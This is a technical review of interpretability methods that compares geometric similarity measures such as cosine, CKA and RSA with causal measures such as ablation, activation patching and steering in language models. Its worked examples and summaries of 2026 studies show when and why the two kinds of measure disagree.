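# Validating interpretability metrics when representational geometry and causal interventions disagree

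## What do geometric and causal measures each tell us about a model?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers rely on two broad kinds of measurement. A geometric measure compares those internal numbers with one another, for instance by taking the angle between two lists of them. A causal measure changes some of the numbers while the network runs and records what happens to the output. Researchers use both as evidence that a network "represents" something or that two abilities rest on the same internal parts. But the two can give conflicting results for the same model, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports for directions that push language models towards particular behaviours.

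The measures are easy to compare when both are used to ask whether two tasks share a mechanism inside one model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "mechanism" to mean the internal numbers, and the operations on them, that together produce a behaviour. For example, a language model that can give the opposite of an English word (big, small) and of a French one (grand, petit) may have one mechanism that works in both languages, or two separate mechanisms with similar results. A vocabulary test can't distinguish these designs because both would pass it. Desai (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, examines the same question for tasks on weekdays, months and other circular sequences by copying internal numbers from one task's run into another's.

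### Activations, layers and directions

Most language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is commonly in the thousands. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

The running activation that goes from the bottom of the stack to the top is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it in two steps: attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position on its own. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the update as

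$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. The activation at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of everything that the layers below have added. At the top, the model converts the activation at the last token into logits, one raw score for each token that could come next, and converts the logits into probabilities.

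An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space that researchers treat as representing a concept or task. Many single neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers use directions even though neurons would be simpler to work with.

A common recipe for finding a direction, which Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, also follow, is to subtract and average. For the English task, a researcher pairs the prompt "The opposite of big is" with "A synonym of big is", records the last token's activation for both at one layer, and does the same for $n$ words:

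$$v_E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i^{\mathrm{opp}}) - h(x_i^{\mathrm{syn}})\right]$$

Whatever the two prompts in a pair share, such as the word and the language, mostly cancels. French prompts give a second direction, $v_F$, in the same way. Other methods combine the outputs of attention heads that carry task information (function vectors) or use the internal state that worked examples in a prompt produce (task vectors). *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) notes that work of this kind does not by itself distinguish a fixed direction for a task from a difference that varies with the input. So $v_E$ is only a candidate for "the opposites direction" until somebody tests it.

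### Geometric measures

Cosine similarity is the simplest geometric measure. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(v_E, v_F) = \frac{v_E \cdot v_F}{\lVert v_E\rVert\,\lVert v_F\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the English and French directions point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. The lengths of the vectors do not affect the score.

A task may need more than one direction, and then the object to compare is a subspace, the flat region that several directions span. Instead of averaging the $n$ English differences, the researcher finds the $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that capture most of their variation and sets them as the columns of a matrix $U_E$; French gives $U_F$. Principal angles describe how two such subspaces lie to each other. The first, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any vector in the English subspace and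 any vector in the French one. The next is the smallest angle still available among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to $\theta_k$. Averaging the squared cosines gives a single score:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(U_E, U_F) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U_E^{\top}U_F\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. When $k=1$, it equals the squared cosine similarity, so it doesn't show whether two directions are aligned or opposed.

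Formulas of the same form appear under other names and do not always measure the same thing. The eigenspace overlap score, included in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), compares subspaces that have one axis per example instead of one per number in the activation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) also works in that space. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), two representations are similar under CCA when an invertible linear map carries one onto the other. That is a much looser standard than lying in the same part of activation space, so a reader who sees "subspace overlap" in a paper needs to know which space it refers to.

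Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, never compares an English vector with a French one directly. It compares two patterns of similarity, in two steps. The researcher first takes the $n$ words in the English task and scores how similar each word's activation is to every other's, which fills a table $S^E$ with entries $S^E_{ij} = s_{\mathrm{in}}(h(x_i), h(x_j))$. The French counterparts fill a table $S^F$. The second step lists the entries below the diagonal of each table and correlates the two lists:

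$$\mathrm{RSA} = s_{\mathrm{out}}\big(\mathrm{v}(S^E), \mathrm{v}(S^F)\big)$$

Fifty words give 1,225 pairs. If "big" lies close to "tall" and far from "wet" in the English task, the score is high when "grand" lies close to "haut" and far from "mouillé" in the French one. Researchers can choose both similarity functions. Klabunde and colleagues report that the original version used Pearson correlation to fill the tables and Spearman rank correlation to compare them.

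Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) rests on the same idea. Let $X$ be a table with one row per English word and one column per number in the activation, and $Y$ the same for French, with the average of each column subtracted. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the formula

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

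The numerator equals the sum of products between matching entries of the two word-by-word similarity tables, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, although it looks like a comparison of columns. CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between those tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Row $i$ must hold the same item in both tables. English and French opposites meet this condition easily because each word has a translation. Weekdays and months don't, because there are seven of one and twelve of the other, so a researcher comparing those tasks would need another way to match items.

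Rotating one set of activations as a whole, or scaling it by a constant factor, does not change CKA, so CKA can be 1 even when two sets with the same shape lie in different subspaces. Suppose three words have the English activations (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0), and their French counterparts have (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1, −1). The distances and dot products among the three points are the same in both languages, so CKA is exactly 1, and so is RSA when its similarity tables use cosine similarity. But every English vector is perpendicular to every French one, so the cosine between counterparts and the overlap of the two subspaces are both 0.

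Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare layers and separately trained networks. The axes of one layer or network have no fixed relation to those of another, so it makes sense to compare only the shape of their representations. English and French activations at the same layer of one model share their axes, so where they lie in that space also carries information, which only cosine similarity and subspace overlap capture.

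### Causal measures

A causal measure needs a number for the output. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "Le contraire de grand est" ("The opposite of big is"), that could be

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{petit}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{vaste})$$

where "vaste" is a synonym of "grand". A positive value means that the model prefers the opposite.

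Ablation removes a component or direction, or replaces it with a reference value, to see what is lost. The ablation effect is the output score before the change minus the score after it:

$$s(S, x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $M$ the output score (such as LD), $S$ the part under test and $\tilde h_S$ the values that replace it. Researchers average the effect over many prompts. The replacement may be zero or the part's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. To take out a single direction $v$ and leave the rest of the activation alone, one subtracts the activation's component along it:

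$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

For the question about opposites, the researcher removes $v_E$, a direction derived only from English prompts, while the model works on French prompts. If LD falls nearly as far as it does after removing $v_F$, the French task depends on something that the English direction contains. That something may be very general, so Barez and colleagues define a specificity score, which is the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. The score is low when a removal ruins arithmetic and grammar as well as opposites.

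Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In the procedure that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, there are three runs. The clean run uses a prompt that leads to the right answer, and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt that leads to a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt with one activation from the clean run in place. Normalised recovery is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

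$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean run scores 4, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 2.5, patching recovers 4.5 points of a 6-point gap, so recovery is 0.75. Most values lie between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range, and they become erratic when the clean and corrupted runs score almost the same.

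Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean activations they replace were necessary to maintain it.

To test whether two tasks share a mechanism, a researcher can copy an activation from one task, the donor, into the other. Suppose the researcher copies an activation from the English prompt "The opposite of fast is" into a French prompt that asks for a synonym of "grand". If the French output then moves from "vaste" towards "petit", the operation of taking an opposite must have transferred, because nothing in the English prompt calls for "petit" itself. Comparison with a matched control makes this result convincing. The control is an intervention of the same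 size at the same site that lacks the content under test, such as an activation from an English synonym prompt. Desai makes the same comparison in the weekday and month tasks, where one donor shifts the sequence by the same amount as the target task and the other by a different amount.

A researcher can also copy a single subspace and leave the rest of the activation as it was. In the simplest version of the formula that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give, the new activation is

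$$\hat h = h_{\mathrm{French}} + P\,(h_{\mathrm{English}} - h_{\mathrm{French}})$$

where $P$ projects onto the chosen subspace. The geometric score and the causal score can then refer to exactly the same part of the activation.

Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the output a chosen way. The model runs with $h + \alpha v$ in place of $h$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, takes the effect on a single prompt to be the steered logit difference minus the unsteered one:

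$$\Delta(x) = \mathrm{LD}_{h+\alpha v}(x) - \mathrm{LD}_{h}(x)$$

One strength may be a lucky or unlucky choice. Tan and colleagues try seven, from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line to the average logit difference and call its slope the steerability, $s$. They also divide one slope by another to see how well a direction from one version of a prompt works on a different version. The same ratio serves for two tasks:

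$$T_{E\to F} = \frac{s(v_E, D_F)}{s(v_F, D_F)}$$

with $D_F$ the set of French prompts. A value near 1 means that the English direction steers the French task about as well as the French task's own direction does. This is a measure of causal transfer, the degree to which an activation or direction from one task, prompt or model has its effect in another. Transfer from English to French need not equal transfer from French to English, whereas the cosine between $v_E$ and $v_F$ is one number for both.

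### Three claims and what counts as evidence for them

Statements such as "the model represents opposites the same way in both languages" run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

Geometric measures can show that information is readable from a model's activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property from activations. If a probe can distinguish prompts that ask for an opposite from prompts that ask for a synonym, the activations contain information about that difference. However, that information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

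Geometric measures assess another claim, that the information is laid out the same way in two cases. The three-word example shows the difference between the shape of a layout and its place.

The remaining claim is that the model's output depends on the information. A model "uses" a representation if its normal computation of the output depends on it, and causal measures differ in how directly they test this. Ablation is the most direct test, because it removes something from an ordinary run. Steering is the least direct, because strong steering can produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. All interventions share a milder form of this problem because, as Grant and colleagues observe, they rely on the assumption that the altered states are realistic for the model.

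| Measure | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for opposite versus synonym | The activations contain the difference | Whether any later layer draws on it |
| Cosine similarity, subspace overlap | The two tasks' directions lie in the same place | Whether either output depends on them |
| RSA, CKA | The words keep the same relations to one another in both tasks | Whether the two sets lie in the same place, and whether either output depends on them |
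| Removing $v_E$ from French runs | French opposites depend on something along $v_E$ | Whether that something is specific to opposites |
| Patching from English into French | An English activation can supply what the French task needs at that site | Whether the French task normally gets it there |
| Steering French runs with $v_E$ | The English direction can push French output towards opposites | Whether the push follows a route that the model takes unaided |

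Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this matching of claims to evidence in statistical terms. Their central term is the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. A probe's estimand is how well a concept can be decoded, and an intervention's is how much the output changes. Their example is a chatbot refusing a request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that intervening there has this effect under the test conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism.

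On this view, a measure is valid for a particular claim when its score tracks whether that claim is true, in the kind of model and at the kind of site where researchers apply it. The measure must compute the right quantity, score high on a positive control (a case where the structure is known to be present), and stay at its null baseline (the score it gives by chance) where the structure is absent. A cosine of 0.9 between $v_E$ and $v_F$ is good evidence that the two directions nearly coincide. To infer a shared mechanism, a researcher must also assume that the model's later layers act on that direction in both languages, and testing that assumption requires an intervention.

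## Why can the two measures disagree when both are computed correctly?

Geometric and causal measures can support opposite conclusions even when both are computed correctly, because they weight directions differently. A geometric measure weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it. A causal measure weights it by how much changing it affects the model's output, which depends on the parameters of the later layers. Those layers can amplify a direction along which the activations barely vary, or be unaffected by one along which they vary a great deal.

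### A two-dimensional example

Take a model whose activations have only two numbers and whose logit difference depends on the second number alone. Its readout, the vector of weights that converts an activation into the output, is $w = (0, 1)$. Suppose that the direction for opposites is $(10, 1)$ in English and $(10, -1)$ in French. The cosine similarity is

$$\frac{10 \cdot 10 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

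so the two look like one direction. But adding a direction $v$ to the activations changes the output by $w \cdot v$, which is +1 for the English direction and −1 for the French one. If the French direction is $(-10, 1)$ instead, the cosine is −0.98 and both directions have the effect +1.

| English direction | French direction | Cosine | Effects on the output | Cosine after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
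| (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 | +1 and −1 | −0.98 |
| (10, 1) | (−10, 1) | −0.98 | +1 and +1 | 0.98 |

RSA and CKA have the same weakness because both are computed from similarities between activations. For vectors like these, the second number contributes about 1 per cent of each dot product.

The last column of the table shows the effect of multiplying the second number of every activation by 100 and dividing the matching readout weight by 100. All outputs stay the same, but the cosines change sign. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, makes the general point that any invertible linear map can be applied to a language model's hidden-layer activations without changing any output probability, provided that the later computation undoes it. A model's behaviour therefore does not determine the angles between its activations.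 *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) draws a related conclusion: the popular idea that models represent concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

This kind of disagreement would be rare if readouts pointed in random directions. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.98 are about 11° apart, and the chance that a random readout gives them effects of opposite sign is that angle divided by 180°, or about 6 per cent. How often the disagreement occurs in trained models therefore depends partly on whether they read from the directions in which their activations vary most.

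### What trained models read

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a formula that separates the two weightings. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the donor's activation and the target's at one site, $d$ a direction of length 1, and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to the activation there. Copying only the part of the donor's activation that lies along $d$ changes the output, to first order, by

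$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)\,(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Activations determine $d \cdot \Delta$, the amount of change along $d$. The factor $w \cdot d$ depends on the layers above, so comparing activations doesn't measure it. When $w \cdot d$ is zero, the patch has no effect, however large the change. Conversely, an intervention can give misleading results when it acts on a dormant direction, one that affects the output but that ordinary inputs never move.

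Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle between the mean change $\Delta$ and the readout direction at the last activation before the output, in tasks where the two possible answers stayed the same throughout. The median angle across thirteen models was 79.7° (cosine 0.18). Two random directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions would usually be closer to 90°, so the readout is somewhat aligned with the change. But at that angle, only about 3 per cent of the change's squared length lies along the readout. Most of the change a geometric measure would detect at this point therefore has no first-order effect on the choice between the two answers.

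*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides a more direct case. The experiment used 23 pairs of matched requests to the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with opposite moral judgements within each pair. Reblitz-Richardson copied the activation at the end of the prompt from one request into the other, measured how far two internal scores moved, one for refusing the request and one for judging it, and then restricted the patch to the directions along which moral content varied most. Patching only the highest-variance component recovered 0.01 of the full effect on refusal and 0.05 of the effect on judgement. Patching the top three together recovered 0.31 and 0.46.

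The component looked like a plausible cause because it aligned more closely than any other component with a separately derived harm direction (cosine 0.35). Patching that harm direction alone recovered 0.31 of the refusal effect, so a single direction could have a sizeable effect, but choosing by variance did not find it. These numbers are point estimates without confidence intervals. A companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), added 19 pairs and obtained 0.03 and 0.05 for the top component. Both scores are projections of activations, not counts of refusals, so the result concerns what changes the model's internal state at that point.

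In some models, one number in the activation vector is as dominant as the 10 in the example. Reblitz-Richardson reports that a single dimension holds 59 per cent of the variance of the residual stream in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Qwen model, directions extracted separately for ethics and for morality have a cosine of 0.90, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the dominant dimension. Such an outlier does not explain the inert component in OLMo-3, where the largest dimension held only 0.2 per cent of the variance at the patched token.

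### What activations alone can establish

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a general result of this kind about training. The quantity in question is Fisher alignment, which compares how two tasks would change a model's weights. It concerns the head, the last layer, which turns the final activation $a$ into one score per label. On each example, the error $e$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, and the gradient $g$ for the head's weights consists of every product of an entry of $a$ with an entry of $e$. A task's Fisher matrix is the average $F = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$. The alignment of tasks $i$ and $j$ is the cosine between their matrices:

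$$A(i,j) = \frac{\langle F_i, F_j\rangle_F}{\lVert F_i\rVert_F\,\lVert F_j\rVert_F}, \qquad \langle F_i, F_j\rangle_F = \mathbb{E}\big[(a \cdot a')^2\,(e \cdot e')^2\big]$$

Here $(a, e)$ comes from task $i$ and $(a', e')$ from task $j$. If the errors of the two tasks are always perpendicular, the alignment is 0, whatever the activations are.

Suppose one network sorts the same photographs into cats and dogs in one task and into indoor and outdoor scenes in another. The activations are identical, so CKA is 1. The head has four labels, and each task spreads its probability over its own two. An error might be $(0.3, -0.3, 0, 0)$ in the animal task and $(0, 0, 0.4, -0.4)$ in the scene task. The dot product is 0 for every pair of examples, so the alignment is also 0. If we instead compare the animal task with itself, the activations don't change, so any measure computed from activations alone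 must give the same score as before, but the alignment is now 1. Sweeney concludes that no function of CKA can give the alignment in all cases, and the same holds for RSA.

The proof applies only to the head. It assumes that the tasks share one set of output labels, that each task assigns probabilities only to its own labels, that the two tasks' labels don't overlap, and that neither Fisher matrix is zero. These conditions give a clean counterexample, and Sweeney does not argue that CKA is always uninformative. On an image model, CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with the exact alignment. Language-model tasks share a vocabulary, so their labels are rarely separate, but Sweeney found a similar failure in them. When the prompt stayed the same and only the answer words changed, activations were identical across tasks. Using activations to choose the best task to train on succeeded 20 per cent of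 the time, which is chance, compared with 66.7 per cent for an estimate of Fisher alignment.

Fisher alignment describes changes to weights, whereas steering and patching change activations. The argument also applies to activations because their effects depend on the readout. If the readout in the two-dimensional example were $(1, 0)$ instead of $(0, 1)$, every activation and geometric score would stay the same, but $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ would both have the effect +10.

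A theorem by Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, seems to point the other way. They ask whether two models that perform the same task share an interpretation, a high-level algorithm that describes how both work. Every network that an interpretation describes is an implementation of it, and two interpretations are equivalent when their implementations are. The distance between the two sets of implementations is $d_{\mathrm{interp}}$. The distance between the models' representations, $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$, is the error that remains after fitting linear maps from each model's activations to the other's. Sun and Toneva prove an upper bound:

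$$d_{\mathrm{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\mathrm{repr}} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta_{\mathrm{out}}$$

They also prove that if the interpretations are equivalent to within $\varepsilon$, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d_{\mathrm{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta_{\mathrm{out}})}{L + 1}$$

Similar representations imply similar interpretations, and very different representations rule them out, but only if the other terms are small. The term $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, so a vague interpretation, which fits many different networks, makes the upper bound loose. $\Delta_{\mathrm{out}}$ limits how much the two models' outputs differ. $\omega$ is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the network from its representations, and $L$ limits how much a small change in those parts can alter the representations.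 The upper bound also requires that the second interpretation have a suitable implementation in the first model's architecture.

The terms $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ reconcile the theorem with Sweeney's result. They are small only if, at every layer, one linear map can predict the output from the representation and another can predict the representation from the output. The two-dimensional example fails this condition. The activations $(10, 1)$ and $(-10, 1)$ both produce the output 1, so any map from output back to activation must return the same activation for both. Since they are 20 apart, the map misses at least one of them by 10 or more, and with $\delta$ that large the bounds rule out almost nothing. In effect, the theorem assumes that activations contain little beyond what the output reflects, which is in doubt when the two measures disagree.

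In practice, Sun and Toneva use interventions as well as geometry. Their method first uses interventions to find components that play no causal role in the task, and alters these components to produce more implementations of the same interpretation. It then checks whether the other model's representations are about as close to the original as these variants are.

### Nonlinear encoding and redundancy

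Unlike the operations discussed so far, some operations have no single direction. Suppose that a model places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday then have a cosine of −0.90, although both mean "one day later". The average of all seven steps is exactly zero, so the usual method of subtracting and averaging would find no direction. But if a later layer uses the angle, replacing Monday's activation with Tuesday's would move the answer forward by one day, and so would replacing Thursday's with Friday's. Picozzi reports that cyclic concepts trace nearly closed rotations in language models, while analogies share a common direction. Sun and Toneva also warn that linear similarity may describe representations on curved surfaces poorly.

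Later layers can also be nonlinear, so the gradient $w$ in the formula for $e(d)$ depends on the activation where it is computed and can differ from prompt to prompt. A single direction may therefore raise the output on one prompt and lower it on another, and a cosine between averaged directions would not show this.

Redundancy tends to produce the opposite pattern, with clear geometric structure and a small causal effect. If two attention heads write the same information into the residual stream and a later layer needs only one copy, removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who ablates one head correctly measures an effect of zero, but would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

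Real models often divide the work in less extreme ways. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews that express their verdict in both an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the model's answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the output still depended on the other word. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* traces refusal in OLMo-3 to many attention heads. The leading head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the heads' specific effect, so removing one head tests only a small part of the mechanism. The top ten accounted for 45 per cent, and it took 67 to reach 80 per cent.

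Information can also be spread over many directions at a single site. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) studies models that learn to make predictions from small datasets. In one of them, the best principal component had a correlation of only 0.30 with the property under test, yet patching the top 64 of 128 components together gave a causal transfer of 0.93. Patching one component would have missed nearly all of this effect.

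### Weighting geometry by sensitivity

Geometric measures can mislead when they weight directions by variance, but researchers can instead weight directions by their effect on the output. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that the natural geometry of a representation should reflect how the model uses it to produce behaviour. They work out the case of representations that softmax converts directly into probabilities, as it does at a language model's last layer.

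Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the idea to earlier layers. A small change $\delta h$ in an activation reaches the last layer as roughly $J\,\delta h$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the last activation with respect to the earlier one. The resulting change in the output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old distribution and the new one, is approximately

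$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta h^{\top} G\,\delta h, \qquad G = J^{\top} H J$$

Each token has an unembedding vector, and the dot product of that vector with the last activation is the token's logit. $H$ is the covariance of these vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. $G$ is called the pullback Fisher metric because it measures changes at an earlier layer by their effect on the outputs. The construction is not new, and *Prompt Geometry* (2026) describes a version of it as standard in work on deep generative models.

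With $G$ in hand, a researcher can compute a weighted cosine:

$$\cos_G(u, v) = \frac{u^{\top} G v}{\sqrt{u^{\top} G u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top} G v}}$$

If the two-dimensional model chooses between two tokens, $G$ has a single nonzero entry, for the second number. The weighted cosine of $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ is then −1, and that of $(10, 1)$ and $(-10, 1)$ is +1, which matches the effects on the output. Rescaling the activations no longer affects the cosine, because $G$ changes to compensate.

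The correction is large in real models. In GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues could compute $G$ exactly, it differed by more than 97 per cent from the closest metric that treats all directions alike, at every layer they tested. Picozzi switched off individual features in Pythia-410M 303 times and compared the actual change in the output with predictions. Predictions computed from $G$ had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual change, compared with 0.896 for the strength of the feature's activation. In that experiment, activation strength alone already gave a mostly correct ranking, which the weighting improved.

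The metric relies on a local approximation, which may be less accurate for the large changes that patching or ablation can make. Picozzi compared steering based on $G$ with ordinary steering and found that as the interventions grew, the measured advantage of using $G$ fell from 92 to 76 per cent of the predicted advantage. The advantage also depends on layer depth. When Wang and colleagues replaced $G$ with an unweighted metric in their own steering method, the unintended change in other tokens' probabilities rose by a median factor of 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B at early and middle layers. The difference was no longer significant at the deepest layers they tested in those models.

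$G$ also counts every change in the next token's probabilities, including changes unrelated to opposites, and it differs from prompt to prompt. It is no longer purely geometric, because the derivatives in $J$ describe what very small interventions would do. Agreement between a $G$-weighted cosine and a steering experiment therefore mainly confirms that the approximation holds, and is not independent evidence of a shared mechanism.

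The causal inner product is a simpler correction that needs no derivatives. For two directions in the space of unembedding vectors, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, write it as

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \gamma'$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The aim is that concepts which can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, should come out perpendicular. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the construction as a change of coordinates that leaves the output probabilities as they were. It transforms the unembedding vectors one way and the activations the opposite way, so the matching product for two last-layer activations is $h^{\top}\Sigma h'$. This is the last-layer Fisher metric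 with equal weight for every token in place of the model's current probabilities. In the two-dimensional example, if the unembedding vectors have a variance of 0.0001 in the first number and 1 in the second, the cosines change from 0.98 to −0.98 and from −0.98 to 0.98, which again matches the effects.

This repair assumes that one covariance matrix for the vocabulary adequately summarizes what matters to the output on every prompt, and it doesn't cover the intermediate layers. Marinov and colleagues applied it to 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models, using word translations as approximate counterfactuals. Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular to each other. But they point out that adjusting for covariance in such a high-dimensional space can produce near-perpendicular directions by itself, so they put more weight on the exceptions, which followed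 known relationships between languages. Adding the directions to activations shifted the odds of the intended words for many concepts but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

Two layers can have matching activations on a dataset but respond differently to slight changes in an image, just as two curves can pass through the same points with different slopes. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) therefore compares two representations by the small input changes that each makes detectable. The method averages $J_f^{\top}J_f$ over many inputs, where $J_f$ contains the derivatives of the layer's activation with respect to the input. The researcher has to decide which input changes count, and this choice affects what the score measures. The score also doesn't measure how later layers use the activation to produce the output, so it would not resolve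 the two-dimensional example. When the task was to match corresponding layers of separately trained image networks, ordinary CKA was right 94.4 per cent of the time and the sensitivity score 93.8 per cent at best.

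## How often do they disagree in language models?

Six studies from 2026 measured both geometry and causal effects in the same language models. They don't give a rate of disagreement, because each uses its own scores and tasks. No geometric score in these studies reliably predicted the size of a causal effect. In one study, a geometric score gave a modest indication of the effect's sign, and in another, one helped identify which parts of an activation mattered.

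### Directions and tasks within one model

*How Far Can You Steer?* has the largest comparison, covering seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The behaviours include sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), refusal, hallucination and a preference for immediate reward. Each behaviour has its own direction, and the experiment tested whether the cosine between two directions predicts how steering with one affects the behaviour associated with the other.

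Seven behaviours make 42 ordered pairs, and measuring each pair at seven depths in four models gives 1,176 results. Each result is the change in the average probability of answers that show one behaviour after adding another behaviour's direction to the model's activations. Every added vector was 20 per cent as long as a typical activation at its layer, so differences in strength could not explain differences in effect.

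The rank correlation between signed cosine and signed transfer was 0.290, averaged over the 28 combinations of model and depth. Directions that were more closely aligned therefore tended to increase each other's behaviours. The correlation was positive in all four models, ranging from 0.214 to 0.372. A permutation test tried all 5,040 possible assignments of the seven behaviour labels, and no other assignment gave a correlation as strong as the true one (p = 1/5,040, or 0.000198). The correlation between the absolute values of cosine and transfer was only 0.042 (p = 0.598).

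Geometry therefore helped predict the sign of an effect but gave almost no information about its size. Even for the sign, a correlation of 0.29 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of that is unavoidable because the cosine is the same for both orders of a pair, while transfer can differ. Size may have been hard to predict because the effects were small. The average absolute transfer was about 0.036 at the depth where it peaked and between 0.006 and 0.016 elsewhere, so minor measurement errors could easily change their ranking.

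The same paper compares its steering vectors with random vectors of equal length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and random vectors that disturbed unrelated outputs by the same amount. All three controls had effects near zero, while the steering vectors produced an average gain of 0.124. But the paper ran these controls only on the behaviour each steering vector was meant to change, so its transfer measurements have no such baseline. A shift of 0.01 in another behaviour could therefore be what any vector of that strength would cause.

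Desai and Pendharkar, in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested transfer between tasks that involve counting around a cycle, such as naming the day two days after Friday. They used nine families of tasks, including weekdays, months, clock positions and musical notes, with shifts of one or two steps in either direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seven families passed both an accuracy test and a geometry test. To pass the geometry test, a family's activations had to form a circle in the right order more clearly than 95 per cent of fits with shuffled labels, on prompt wordings not used to find the circle.

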